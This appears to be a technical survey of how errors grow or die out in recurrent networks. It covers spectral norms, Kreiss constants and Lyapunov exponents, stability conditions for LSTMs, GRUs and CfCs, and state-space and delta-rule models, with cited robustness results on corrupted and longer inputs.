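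A change of units gives a better bound. Multiply the second coordinate by 10, so that an error of 1 on the second unit counts as 10. In these coordinates the weight of 2 becomes 0.2, and the matrix is

$$D B D^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its spectral norm is 0.61, so every error shrinks by at least 39% per update when measured in the new coordinates. Converting to these coordinates and back multiplies the error by at most 10, so after $k$ updates the error is at most $10 \times 0.61^k$ times its initial size. This bound is worse than the original one for a single update but better from the second update onwards, and it goes to zero as $k$ grows.

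The rescaled bound also holds with tanh, whatever the inputs. The slopes multiply each unit separately and so does the rescaling, which means the order of the two operations doesn't matter:

$$D\,(S_t B)\,D^{-1} = S_t\,(D B D^{-1})$$

The slopes are at most 1, so the norm on the right is at most 0.61 at every step. If errors of size up to $q$ arrive at every step, their total stays below $10q/(1-0.61)$, or about $26q$. The original spectral norm gives no bound here. In the linear case, a constant error can grow to $8.5q$, so the rescaled bound is about three times too large.

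A matrix $W$ is *diagonally Schur stable* if some rescaling of individual units reduces its spectral norm below 1. *Investigating echo state networks dynamics by means of recurrence analysis* (2016) states the condition in an equivalent form: there is a diagonal matrix $P$ with positive entries such that $W^T P W - P$ is negative definite. Choosing $P = D^2$ turns one form into the other. For networks with two units, Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, give a test that needs no search for $D$:

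$$|\det W| < 1, \qquad |w_{11} + w_{22}| < 1 + \det W, \qquad |w_{11} - w_{22}| < 1 - \det W$$

For $B$ the determinant is 0.25, the sum of the diagonal entries is 1 and their difference is 0, so all three conditions hold.

### Why a small spectral radius is not enough with tanh

Any matrix with a spectral radius below 1 has a spectral norm below 1 in some system of coordinates, though the new coordinates may mix the units. In a linear network this settles the matter: errors die out in those coordinates, and therefore in the original ones. With tanh the argument can fail. If an invertible matrix $P$ mixes units, then

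$$P\,(S_t W)\,P^{-1} = (P S_t P^{-1})\,(P W P^{-1})$$

The second factor shrinks every error, but the first is generally no longer diagonal and can stretch errors by more than the second shrinks them.

Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel found a network with two units in which this happens. They were studying echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and fixed while training adjusts only the output weights. Such a network has the *echo state property* if the effect of its starting state vanishes over time. Many users tried to obtain this property by scaling the recurrent matrix to a spectral radius below 1. The counterexample is

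$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ -0.012 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a spectral radius of 0.977 and no input. Small errors around the zero state die out, but from many other starting points the hidden state settles at (0.999, 0.438) or at (−0.999, −0.438). An error large enough to push the state into one of these regions therefore never disappears.

The second unit amplifies its own activity by 1.1, and a weak negative signal from the first unit, with a weight of −0.012, counteracts this growth. Once the first unit saturates near 1, its output barely responds to the second unit and no longer counteracts the growth. Setting the first slope to 0 and the second to 1 gives a Jacobian with an eigenvalue of 1.1. Smaller slopes can therefore increase the Jacobian's spectral radius, although they can never raise its spectral norm above that of $W$. The matrix also fails the third condition of the test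 because 1.1 is not below 0.88.

Errors can die out even when the spectral radius is above 1. In the earlier one-unit network with $W = 1.5$ and a true input of 0.2, the error reaches 0.188 at the second step but then falls to 0.114, 0.040 and 0.011, because the input drives the unit into the flatter part of tanh. With an input of 0, the same unit has two stable states, near 0.86 and −0.86, and an error that moves it from one to the other is permanent. Yildiz and colleagues note that a spectral radius well above 1 works best in many applications.

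The old rule of keeping the spectral radius below 1 is more reliable for large random networks. The 2016 study of echo state networks describes it as "sufficient in practice", because with enough units the update then shrinks errors with high probability. *Chasing the Echo State Property* (2018) calls the sufficient conditions derived for arbitrary inputs very restrictive, and names diagonal Schur stability as the tightest known. Trained recurrent matrices aren't random, though, so the result for typical random matrices doesn't guarantee that errors will shrink in trained networks.

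### Transient growth and the Kreiss constant

In the example with $B$, the error doubles before it fades. Temporary growth in a system whose eigenvalues all lie inside the unit circle is called *transient growth*, and it requires a non-normal matrix. For a normal matrix, the norm of the $k$-th power equals the $k$-th power of the spectral radius, so if the radius is below 1, every error shrinks from the first update.

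The spectral radius gives the long-run rate at which an error grows or shrinks, since $\|W^k\|^{1/k}$ approaches it as $k$ grows. *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (2019) points out that it gives no information about how the error behaves in the early steps. A driving agent can therefore steer off the road at the second step even when the spectral radius is small.

If $W$ has a full set of eigenvectors, the matrix $V$ with these eigenvectors as columns gives a bound on the growth. Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, uses it to study training algorithms, but it applies to any fixed matrix:

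$$\|W^k\| \leq \kappa(V)\,\rho(W)^k, \qquad \kappa(V) = \|V\|\,\|V^{-1}\|$$

Here $\rho(W)$ is the spectral radius. The factor $\kappa(V)$ is 1 if the eigenvectors are orthogonal unit vectors and grows as they get closer to pointing in the same direction. With a spectral radius of 0.99 and $\kappa(V) = 1000$, the bound allows errors to stay above their original size for about 700 steps. The bound doesn't apply to $B$, because $B$ has only one independent eigenvector.

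For any square matrix $W$ and a chosen $\varepsilon$, the *pseudospectrum* is the set of all eigenvalues that $W$ can acquire through a change of spectral norm at most $\varepsilon$. Such a change moves the eigenvalues of a normal matrix by at most $\varepsilon$, but it can move those of a non-normal matrix much further. In $B$, raising the bottom-left entry from 0 to 0.125 moves one eigenvalue from 0.5 to 1. Without the weight of 2, moving an eigenvalue that far would take a change of spectral norm at least 0.5.

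The *Kreiss constant* $K$ relates this sensitivity to the growth of errors. Write $\rho_\varepsilon(W)$ for the largest absolute value in the pseudospectrum. Then

$$K = \sup_{\varepsilon > 0} \frac{\rho_\varepsilon(W) - 1}{\varepsilon} = \sup_{|z| > 1} (|z| - 1)\,\|(zI - W)^{-1}\|$$

where $z$ ranges over complex numbers outside the unit circle. The Kreiss matrix theorem states that

$$K \leq \sup_{k \geq 0} \|W^k\| \leq e\,n\,K$$

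with $e \approx 2.718$ and $n$ the number of units. The quantity in the middle is the largest power norm, which *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for $J$-Selfadjoint Matrices* (2026) describes as the largest amplification over all starting states and all times. Ghosh prints the upper limit without the factor $e$, but the usual statement includes it.

The lower half of the theorem is much easier to prove than the upper half. Suppose that no power of $W$ has a norm above $M$. For $|z| > 1$, the inverse $(zI - W)^{-1}$ equals the sum of $W^k/z^{k+1}$ over all $k \geq 0$. The norm of this sum is at most $M(1/|z| + 1/|z|^2 + \dots) = M/(|z|-1)$. Therefore $(|z|-1)\,\|(zI - W)^{-1}\| \leq M$ for every such $z$, so $K \leq M$.

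For $B$, the supremum occurs at $z = 11/6$, and $K = 1.25$. The theorem then places the largest power norm between 1.25 and 6.80, and the true value is 2.12. The upper limit is $en$ times the lower one, a factor of 174 for a network with 64 units. A large $K$ therefore proves that some error grows, but a moderate $K$ leaves a wide range of possible values for the largest power norm. For a small matrix, computing the norms of the first few hundred powers directly is more informative.

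Transient growth can become severe as a matrix gets larger. Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimizing the Kreiss Constant*, computed the continuous-time version of $K$ for a family of banded matrices known for their sensitive eigenvalues. The constant rose from about 1.2 for a matrix with 10 rows to about 135 for one with 50. They also used feedback control to reduce the constant, reasoning that in nonlinear systems a large transient can trigger instability that the eigenvalues of the linear part don't predict.

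All these results concern powers of one fixed matrix. They describe a tanh network only near a resting state with constant input, where the slopes of the tanh units hardly change. Away from such a state, each update multiplies a small error by a different Jacobian.

### An early study of trained networks

In 2018, Sengupta and Friston plotted pseudospectra for the trained networks whose Henrici numbers they had computed. In the addition and film-review tasks, some recurrent matrices had a few eigenvalues outside the unit circle, although the LSTMs and GRUs were over 99% accurate at addition and about 84 to 86% accurate on the reviews. The film-review plots suggested that tiny weight changes could push more eigenvalues outside the circle, which Sengupta and Friston took as a sign of transient growth.

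They then divided the recurrent matrices by an estimate of the largest singular value. This moved the eigenvalues inside the unit circle, but the pseudospectra became more sensitive to small changes in the weights. They concluded that the networks had become stable but more brittle, and that stability and robustness need to be treated separately.

The experiment is weak evidence about shifted inputs because Sengupta and Friston considered changes to the weights and did not test the networks on corrupted inputs. Part of the added sensitivity may come from the rescaling. A change of size $\varepsilon$ to $W/4$ has the same relative effect as a change of size $4\varepsilon$ to $W$, so dividing a matrix by 4 widens its pseudospectrum relative to its eigenvalues even though the matrix is otherwise unchanged.

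Dividing a matrix by its exact spectral norm would rule out transient growth, because every power of a matrix with norm 1 has norm at most 1. The paper's estimate of the norm came from a single round of power iteration and was probably too low, so some growth may have remained, but the paper reports that more rounds hardly changed the plots. The brittleness it found is therefore mostly sensitivity to changes in the weights, which a network can have without amplifying errors in its hidden state. The results on handwritten digits add little, since the LSTM failed to converge and the GRU was only about 19 to 22% accurate.

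### Growth along actual trajectories

Bounds based on $W$ alone have to allow for every possible sequence of slopes. *Lyapunov exponents* instead use the slopes that occur when the network runs on real inputs. Let $T_t = J_t \cdots J_1$ be the product of the Jacobians along one trajectory. The exponents are the average growth rates of its singular values:

$$\lambda_i = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t} \log \sigma_i(T_t)$$

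In the long run, a typical small error grows or shrinks by a factor of $e^{\lambda_1}$ per step, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest exponent. If $\lambda_1$ is negative, small errors die out. If it is positive, they grow until tanh limits them, and the network is *chaotic*. For a linear network, the exponents are the logarithms of the absolute eigenvalues of $W$. The unit with $W = 1.5$ and an input of 0.2 has an exponent of −1.45, so a small error eventually shrinks to about 24% of its size at each step, even though the exponent of a linear unit with the same weight, $\log 1.5$, is positive.

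Multiplying hundreds of Jacobians and then computing singular values is numerically unreliable, because the largest ones swamp the rest. Vogt and colleagues use a standard method that avoids this:

1. Start with $n$ orthogonal vectors of length 1 and feed the network a recorded input sequence.
2. At each step, multiply all the vectors by the current Jacobian.
3. Make the vectors orthogonal and of length 1 again with a QR decomposition, and record the stretch of each vector.
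4. Average the logarithms of the stretches over time, and then over several input sequences.

They applied it to LSTMs that predicted the next character in *War and Peace* or the next frame of motion-capture data. With ten sequences of 100 steps, the calculation took about 4% as long as training. They wanted to predict which networks would train well, so their experiments don't show whether the exponents also predict robustness.

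If the inputs come from a stationary distribution, all typical input sequences give the same exponents, but these exponents depend on the distribution. Negative exponents on clean images therefore don't guarantee negative exponents on dark ones, where the units may operate on steeper parts of tanh. Exponents calculated from recorded clean data have to be recalculated for shifted data.

A negative exponent also guarantees only that small errors die out. With an input of 0, the unit with $W = 1.5$ has an exponent of −0.93 at each of its two stable states, but a large error can still move it permanently from one to the other. In *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent*, Wainrib and Galtier accordingly present their test for random networks with inputs as a local version of the echo state property.

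Random networks show how far the spectral norm can be from the actual growth rate. In the model that Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, analyses, the weights of a tanh network with $N$ units are independent and have variance $g^2/N$. For large $N$ the spectral radius is close to $g$ and the spectral norm close to $2g$. Without inputs, and without a leak term that carries part of the old state over unchanged, the largest exponent in the chaotic regime is

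$$\lambda_1 = \log\left(g\,\sqrt{\text{mean squared slope}}\right)$$

Multiplying by $W$ scales a random error by a factor of $g$ on average, and slopes below 1 then shrink it. When $g$ is below 1, the network settles at zero, where all slopes are 1 and every Lyapunov exponent is negative. For example, at $g = 0.9$ the spectral norm is about 1.8, so the bound $\sigma_1^T$ allows errors to grow by a factor of about 360 over ten steps, even though small errors eventually shrink by at least 10% per step.

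Clark also calculates the other exponents in the chaotic regime, which Engelken and colleagues had earlier computed by simulation. Those simulations showed that even strongly chaotic continuous-time networks settle onto a set of states whose dimension stays below about a tenth of $N$. A network can therefore have a positive largest exponent and still contract in most directions. Clark's results agree closely with simulations of 4,096 units, but the derivation assumes without proof that two limits can be exchanged, and the weights are random rather than trained.

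Like the spectral radius, Lyapunov exponents describe only long-run behavior. Both exponents of $B$ are −0.69, even though an error can double at the first update. *Finite-time* exponents average the growth rate over a chosen number of steps, and *KPFlow* (2025) describes them as measuring stability along a particular trajectory over a limited period. For $B$, the largest finite-time exponent is 0.75 after one step, 0.35 after two, 0.14 after three, about zero after four, and negative from the fifth. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) uses these exponents to make neural ODEs, a class of continuous-time networks, more robust. For an agent that acts for a known number of steps, finite-time exponents are more relevant than the long-run average.

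### Singular-value decay over several updates

Fast decay in $W$ means that one update passes on few directions of error. Whether several updates do the same depends on how the output directions of one update line up with the sensitive directions of the next. Expanding two multiplications by $W$, with the slopes $S$ between them, gives

$$W S W = \sum_{i,j} \sigma_i \sigma_j\,(v_i^T S u_j)\,u_i v_j^T$$

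The first update sends an error along $v_j$ to the direction $u_j$, and the slopes then modify it. The number $v_i^T S u_j$ measures how much of the result lies along $v_i$, the direction that the second update stretches by $\sigma_i$. The singular values of $W$ don't determine these numbers.

Two matrices can have the same spectral norm, stable rank and decay curve, yet an error can grow under one and die out under the other. Let $W = 1.5\,u v^T$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1, and ignore the slopes. The only nonzero singular value of $W$ is 1.5, whatever the directions of $u$ and $v$. If $u = v$, an error along $v$ grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step and is 7.6 times its original size after five. If $u$ is orthogonal to $v$, the first update moves the error to a direction that the second update erases, so nothing remains after two steps.

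Singular-value decay can even disappear from one update to the next. Suppose the output directions of the 64 by 64 halving matrix (singular values 2, 1, 0.5 and so on) are its input directions in reverse order, so that the error one update stretches most is the error the next update shrinks most. Over two updates, each direction is multiplied by two singular values whose product is always $2^{-61}$. The square of the matrix is therefore $2^{-61}$ times the identity. Its stable rank is 64, compared with 1.33 for the matrix itself, and it removes practically every error. If the output directions instead match the input directions in the same order, the top singular value after $k$ updates is $2^k$ and the second is 1, so the decay becomes steeper while the worst error keeps growing.

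The slopes can also create decay that $W$ doesn't have. Consider 64 units in a ring, each passing its activity on to the next unchanged. All 64 singular values of $W$ are 1. Suppose a strong bias saturates one unit so strongly that its slope is practically 0, while the other slopes stay near 1. Every error then disappears when it reaches that unit. The product of the Jacobians preserves 63 directions after one update, 32 after 32 and none after 64.

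Over long periods, the singular values of a product of Jacobians usually decay steeply because the exponents differ. The ratio of the second singular value to the first changes roughly as $e^{(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)t}$, so even a small gap between these exponents eventually leaves a single dominant direction. In the stable random networks that Clark describes, again without a leak, each step multiplies an error in the direction a fraction $x$ of the way down the list by $g\sqrt{1-x}$. After 100 steps, an error a tenth of the way down is about 200 times smaller than one that started at the same size in the leading direction.

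Vogt and colleagues propose the variance of the Lyapunov exponents as a measure of how much stability differs between directions, a long-run counterpart to singular-value decay. For a fixed number of steps $T$, the singular values of the product $J_T \cdots J_1$ measure error growth in different directions more directly. The largest singular value bounds the growth of a small error over those steps, and the product's stable rank determines how far the root-mean-square growth of random errors falls below that bound. Both can differ between clean and shifted inputs, even with the same $W$.

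## Gated networks and linear state-space layers

A spectral norm of 1 means different things in different architectures. A plain recurrent network multiplies its hidden state by a single recurrent matrix $W$. Gated networks have several recurrent matrices, and some also carry part of the old state forward without multiplying it by any of them. Many recent language models use linear recurrences that compute a new transition matrix from each input, so they have no single $W$ to measure.

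### LSTMs and GRUs

A *gate* is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that a network computes from its current input and previous hidden state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a forget gate $f$, an input gate $i$ and an output gate $o$. Besides the hidden state it carries a second vector, the cell $c$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

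Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\tilde c_t$ is a candidate value from a tanh layer. The gates have recurrent matrices $W_f$, $W_i$ and $W_o$, and the candidate has $W_c$.

An LSTM can retain errors even when its four recurrent matrices are zero and so have spectral norms of zero. A plain network with a zero recurrent matrix would lose any error at the next step. In the LSTM, a forget-gate bias of 4.6 sets $f$ to about 0.99, so an error in the cell shrinks by only 1% per step, and half of it remains after about 69 steps. If the same error is added at every step, it builds up as it can in a plain network with a spectral norm of 0.99.

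If the matrices are not zero, small errors $\delta c$ and $\delta h$ follow

$$\delta c_t = f_t \odot \delta c_{t-1} + K_t\,\delta h_{t-1}$$

$$K_t = \mathrm{diag}(c_{t-1} f_t(1-f_t))\,W_f + \mathrm{diag}(\tilde c_t\, i_t(1-i_t))\,W_i + \mathrm{diag}(i_t(1-\tilde c_t^2))\,W_c$$

$$\delta h_t = \mathrm{diag}(o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t))\,\delta c_t + \mathrm{diag}(\tanh(c_t)\,o_t(1-o_t))\,W_o\,\delta h_{t-1}$$

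The slope of a gate, $f(1-f)$, is at most 1/4, so the terms with $W_i$ and $W_o$ contribute at most a quarter of those matrices' norms. The term with $W_f$ has no fixed limit, because it is also multiplied by the cell's value. If the forget gate never exceeds 0.99, the cell can reach 100. If the gate drops to 0.5 when the cell is at 100, $W_f$ is multiplied by 25. The same matrix can therefore shrink an error to almost nothing or amplify it greatly, depending on the cell's value.

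The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell. Its update gate $z$ mixes the old hidden state with a candidate $\tilde h$, and its reset gate $m$ acts on the old state inside the candidate:

$$h_t = z \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z) \odot \tilde h, \qquad \tilde h = \tanh(W_h(m \odot h_{t-1}) + \dots)$$

where the dots stand for the input and bias terms. Its Jacobian is

$$J_t = \mathrm{diag}(z) + \mathrm{diag}((h_{t-1}-\tilde h)\,z(1-z))\,W_z + \mathrm{diag}((1-z)(1-\tilde h^2))\,W_h\,[\mathrm{diag}(m) + \mathrm{diag}(h_{t-1}\,m(1-m))\,W_m]$$

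The first term contains no recurrent matrix, so an error also takes about 69 steps to halve in a GRU with $z = 0.99$ and recurrent matrices set to zero.

### The CfC

The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) looks similar, but its gate $g$ mixes two new candidates and never the old state itself:

$$h_t = g \odot G + (1-g) \odot H$$

$G$ and $H$ are both plain tanh networks with recurrent matrices $W_G$ and $W_H$, and $g$ is the logistic function of a linear layer with recurrent matrix $W_F$. The product rule gives

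$$J_t = \mathrm{diag}(g(1-G^2))\,W_G + \mathrm{diag}((1-g)(1-H^2))\,W_H + \mathrm{diag}((G-H)\,g(1-g))\,W_F$$

With all three matrices at zero, the Jacobian is zero and the CfC forgets everything in one step, as a plain network does.

$G$ and $H$ differ by at most 2 and $g(1-g)$ is at most 1/4, so the third term's spectral norm is at most half that of $W_F$. The sum of the first two terms has a norm of at most $\sqrt{\|W_G\|^2 + \|W_H\|^2}$. Its norm can exceed both $\|W_G\|$ and $\|W_H\|$ because the gate can take one unit's value from $G$ and another's from $H$. If all three matrices have norm 1, the bound for the CfC is $\sqrt{2} + 0.5$, or about 1.91, compared with 1 for a plain network.

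The true maximum can be much lower because the third term is largest when $G$ and $H$ are near 1 and −1, where tanh is flat and the other two terms nearly vanish. For a single unit with all three weights at 1, the largest possible derivative is 1.06. Raising the gate's weight to 4 lets the derivative approach 2, even though neither candidate network can enlarge an error by itself.

The Jacobian in the appendix of Tumma and colleagues differs from this one in its last term, which contains $1 - g(1-g)W_F$ instead of $-g(1-g)W_F$, the derivative of $1-g$. The extra 1 must be an error, since it leaves a nonzero Jacobian when all the recurrent matrices are zero. Their LSTM formula also adds $f_t$ to the derivative of the cell with respect to the previous hidden state, although $f_t$ belongs in the derivative with respect to the previous cell. These errors don't affect their spectral norms or decay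 curves, which depend only on the weights, but would affect their plots of gradients over time if they computed the gradients from the printed formulas.

Tumma and colleagues assume that lower norms go with a lower Lipschitz constant when they compare ranks and sparsities within one architecture. They concede that this assumption is less reasonable between plain networks, LSTMs and CfCs because the update rules differ so much, and they give the same warning about singular-value decay. To compare architectures, they prefer to count the dimensions that the hidden state occupies during a run. However, they still include lower recurrent norms in trained CfCs in their explanation of why CfCs are more robust.

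### Conditions that guarantee stability

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a network stable if every update brings any two hidden states closer together by at least a fixed factor, whatever the input. For a plain tanh network, a spectral norm below 1 is enough. Their conditions for the LSTM involve all four recurrent matrices and the largest value $F$ that the forget gate can take. They use the infinity norm, which is the largest sum of absolute entries in any row:

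| Largest forget-gate value $F$ | Limit for $W_i$ and $W_o$, $1-F$ | Limit for $W_c$, $(1-F)/4$ | Limit for $W_f$, $(1-F)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

Under these conditions, a block of several updates shrinks every error, and the number of updates needed grows with the logarithm of the network's size. The longer the cell's memory, the closer the recurrent matrices must be to zero. The infinity norm can't be calculated from the spectral norm alone. For example, a random 64 by 64 orthogonal matrix has spectral norm 1, but the absolute entries in a typical row add up to about 6.4.

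Miller and Hardt then tested how much these restrictions hurt performance. They trained plain networks and LSTMs on four sequence tasks, then trained them again while forcing the weights to satisfy the conditions. The plain networks did about as well as before. The LSTMs did as well on Bach chorales and nearly as well at labelling words in travel queries, but they got worse at language modelling, where perplexity (lower is better) rose from 95.7 to 113.2 on Wikitext-2. The unconstrained language models, however, were stable in practice. On real text, even for the worst pair of reachable hidden states they could find, errors shrank over blocks of about 80 updates for character models and 100 for word models. This is some evidence that the conditions are much stricter than necessary, but it applies only to inputs like the training data.

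Control engineers use a related property, *input-to-state stability*, which means that bounded inputs keep the state bounded and the effect of the starting state fades. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, derived a sufficient condition for LSTMs and tried their approach on a model of a chemical process that neutralises acid. For shifted inputs the *incremental* version is more useful. It bounds the distance between two runs by a part that fades with time and a part that depends on how far apart the inputs are. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that a GRU whose state starts between −1 and 1 has this property if

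$$\|W_h\|_\infty \left(\tfrac14 \|W_m\|_\infty + \bar m\right) < 1 - \frac{1+\bar h}{4(1-\bar z)}\,\|W_z\|_\infty$$

where $\bar m$, $\bar h$ and $\bar z$ are upper bounds on the reset gate, the candidate and the update gate. With $\bar z = 0.99$ and $\bar h$ near 1, the rows of $W_z$ must add up to less than 0.02. Zero recurrent matrices always satisfy the condition, including in the GRU that keeps half of an error for 69 steps, so the guarantee is no promise of quick recovery. It also assumes inputs between −1 and 1, and a faulty sensor may not respect that range.

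The survey *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) collects such conditions. The condition for echo state networks still uses the recurrent matrix's spectral norm directly, whereas the LSTM and GRU conditions combine several matrices. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes the strictness of the GRU conditions to worst-case norm bounds. For the LSTM, *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) replaces an earlier Euclidean-norm condition with an infinity-norm one. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) loosens the LSTM requirements by using tighter bounds on the states the network can reach. The recurrent matrix's own spectral radius does not determine whether the network is stable, so the paper tests whether a comparison matrix, built from bounds on the whole layer, has a spectral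 radius below 1.

### Diagonal transitions

State-space layers drop the tanh between one state and the next:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In Mamba, a widely used design of this kind, the network computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size from the current input. *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Mamba's transition matrix $A_t$ as diagonal, with every entry between 0 and 1. Mamba-2 further restricts $A_t$ to a single number times the identity.

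A diagonal matrix is normal, so its spectral norm and spectral radius both equal its largest absolute entry. Products of diagonal matrices are also diagonal, which rules out transient growth. In Mamba-2, all singular values of $A_t$ are equal, so the normalised decay curve is flat whether the transition keeps 99% of the state or 1%.

The gain also depends on the input and output maps. If the state has one entry and the transition, input and output maps have fixed values $a$, $b$ and $c$, a constant input error $d$ eventually changes the output by $cbd/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.9$, this change is $10d$ when $b = c = 1$ and $1000d$ when $b = c = 10$, although the spectral norm of the transition is 0.9 in both cases.

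A shifted input also changes the transition itself. Writing a tilde for the run with shifted inputs, the error is

$$e_t = \tilde A_t e_{t-1} + (\tilde A_t - A_t)\,h_{t-1} + (\tilde B_t \tilde x_t - B_t x_t)$$

If an entry of the state is 100 and the shift lowers the corresponding entry of $A_t$ from 0.99 to 0.95, the middle term adds an error of size 4 in one step, even though both transitions shrink existing errors. Lyapunov exponents calculated along a fixed input sequence do not capture this term. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (Zubić and Scaramuzza, 2025) mentions an earlier analysis that found no positive exponents in Mamba and inferred robustness to small perturbations. That inference is justified for errors in the state but not for errors in the inputs that set the transition.

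### Delta-rule transitions

Another family of models stores a matrix $S$ that associates keys with values. For each input the network computes a key $k$, a value $v$ and a write strength $\beta$, then corrects what $S$ returns for that key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I - \beta k k^T) + \beta v k^T$$

*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) traces this *delta rule* from fast-weight networks of the early 1990s to DeltaNet and its successors. *Improving Bilinear RNN with Closed-loop Control* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists Gated DeltaNet, TTT and RWKV-7 among recent models that use the rule, and proposes another with a scalar-plus-low-rank transition.

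If $k$ is a unit vector, the $n \times n$ transition $I - \beta k k^T$ multiplies errors along $k$ by $1-\beta$ and leaves errors orthogonal to $k$ unchanged. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives its eigenvalues as 1 (repeated $n-1$ times) and $1-\beta$. The matrix is symmetric, so its singular values are 1 (repeated $n-1$ times) and $|1-\beta|$. For $n = 64$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 2, the spectral norm is 1 and the stable rank is between 63 and 64.

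The singular values of each transition indicate very little about how long errors last. Suppose that $\beta = 1$. If the next 64 keys are orthogonal to one another, the updates erase every error in $S$. If the 64 keys are identical, the updates erase errors in one direction and leave errors in the other 63 unchanged. Each transition has the same singular values in both cases.

Designers also choose this spectrum for reasons unrelated to robustness. *DeltaProduct* (2025) describes the original DeltaNet as keeping $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Doubling that range allows negative eigenvalues, which help a model track a changing state, such as whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that linear recurrences restricted to positive eigenvalues cannot learn this parity task.

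*SANE* (2026), which concerns the stability of delta-rule models on extremely long inputs, writes RWKV-7's transition matrix as $\mathrm{diag}(w) - k^T(k \odot a)$, where $k$ is a row vector of length 1 and the entries of $w$ and $a$ lie between 0 and 1. This matrix need not be symmetric, so its spectral norm can exceed its largest eigenvalue. For example, with two entries, $w$ close to (1, 1), $a$ close to (1, 0) and both entries of $k$ equal, the eigenvalues are about 1 and 0.5, but the spectral norm is about 1.14, so errors can grow for a step.

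### Measurements on corrupted and longer inputs

Image classifiers built from state-space layers have had mixed results in robustness tests. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), the smaller versions of VMamba and MambaVision lost less accuracy on corrupted images than comparable Swin and ConvNeXt models, but among the larger models a vision transformer had the lowest corruption error, possibly because of its extra pretraining. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) found that VMamba did well on artistic renditions of objects, but its results on corrupted images improved less reliably with model size. The limit of 1 on the transition's spectral norm can't explain these differences, because it is the same for every model size and every kind of distribution shift.

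*MuonSSM* (2026) is closer to a controlled comparison, because it changes only the Mamba blocks in an image classifier, replacing them with a version that includes an orthogonalisation step. It reports lower error on corrupted images. Orthogonalising a matrix makes its singular values equal, so they no longer decay. The result is a reason to doubt that faster decay is always better, though it doesn't directly test decay in the transition matrix.

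*Efficient Unstructured Pruning of Mamba State-Space Models for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025) swapped and inserted words in a text classification task. The full Mamba model lost 19.8% accuracy on average, while a model pruned to half its weights by the study's own method lost 16.6% and one pruned by weight size lost 21.7%. Pruning can help or hurt robustness depending on which weights it removes, and Mamba's transition has a norm below 1 in either case.

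*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) reports that a Mamba forecaster's squared error rose from 0.00184 to 0.03253 at the highest level of Gaussian input noise. Under a worst-case perturbation of size 0.1, its error rose about 17-fold, while a Transformer's nearly doubled. The study does not rank the two models because neither had meaningful skill at predicting returns. Still, the result shows that a network can be highly sensitive to input perturbations even when its transition cannot amplify errors.

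The strongest evidence for transition spectra as a measure of robustness comes from inputs longer than those in training. Lu and colleagues fed long documents to a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters and found that the largest state norm rose from about 131 at 1,000 tokens to 1,331 at 8,000. They attribute exploding states to eigenvalues near 1 and vanishing states to eigenvalues near 0, and report that rescaling the spectrum improved performance on long inputs more than rescaling the step sizes did. Their explanation of vanishing states is doubtful, because their formula has the state vanish as all eigenvalues approach 0, but in the recurrence they analyse the state would then approach $Bx_t$.

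*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) also found state norms that grow with length in a smaller Mamba-2 model, but disputes that large norms cause the failure on long sequences. Training the model from states left over from other sequences fixed the failure, even though it raised the norms at almost every position. The paper concludes that the model fails when it reaches states unlike those in its training. Rescaling the spectrum may work because it keeps states within the range covered in training. If so, the right spectrum depends on the training data, and a smaller norm isn't better in itself.

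Zubić and Scaramuzza tested whether a more stable recurrence gives better outputs. During training, they penalised violations of a stability condition on Mamba's transition, input and output maps. In its simplest form, one part of the condition requires the transition's spectral norm to stay below about 0.999. Across seven forecasting datasets and four prediction horizons, the penalty reduced the average violation by 92% and left accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. They then corrupted the inputs in five ways, including noise, spikes and missing blocks. The internal measures of stability improved, but the forecasts were no more accurate than without the penalty. The penalty was soft and applied only to the Mamba part of a model that also contained an attention branch, so a stricter constraint on the whole network might do better.

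## How a shifted input reaches the hidden state and returns through the environment

Tumma and colleagues add an error directly to the hidden state, but when a real image is darkened, the convolutional layers and the input matrix determine the error's size and direction before $W$ multiplies it. If the network also acts on its surroundings, an error can persist in the environment after it has disappeared from the hidden state.

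### From pixels to the hidden state

Write $p$ for a small change in the pixels of one image and $F$ for the Jacobian of the convolutional layers. If the next image is clean, the errors in the hidden state after the first and second updates are

$$e_1 \approx S_1 W_{in} F p, \qquad e_2 \approx S_2 W S_1 W_{in} F p$$

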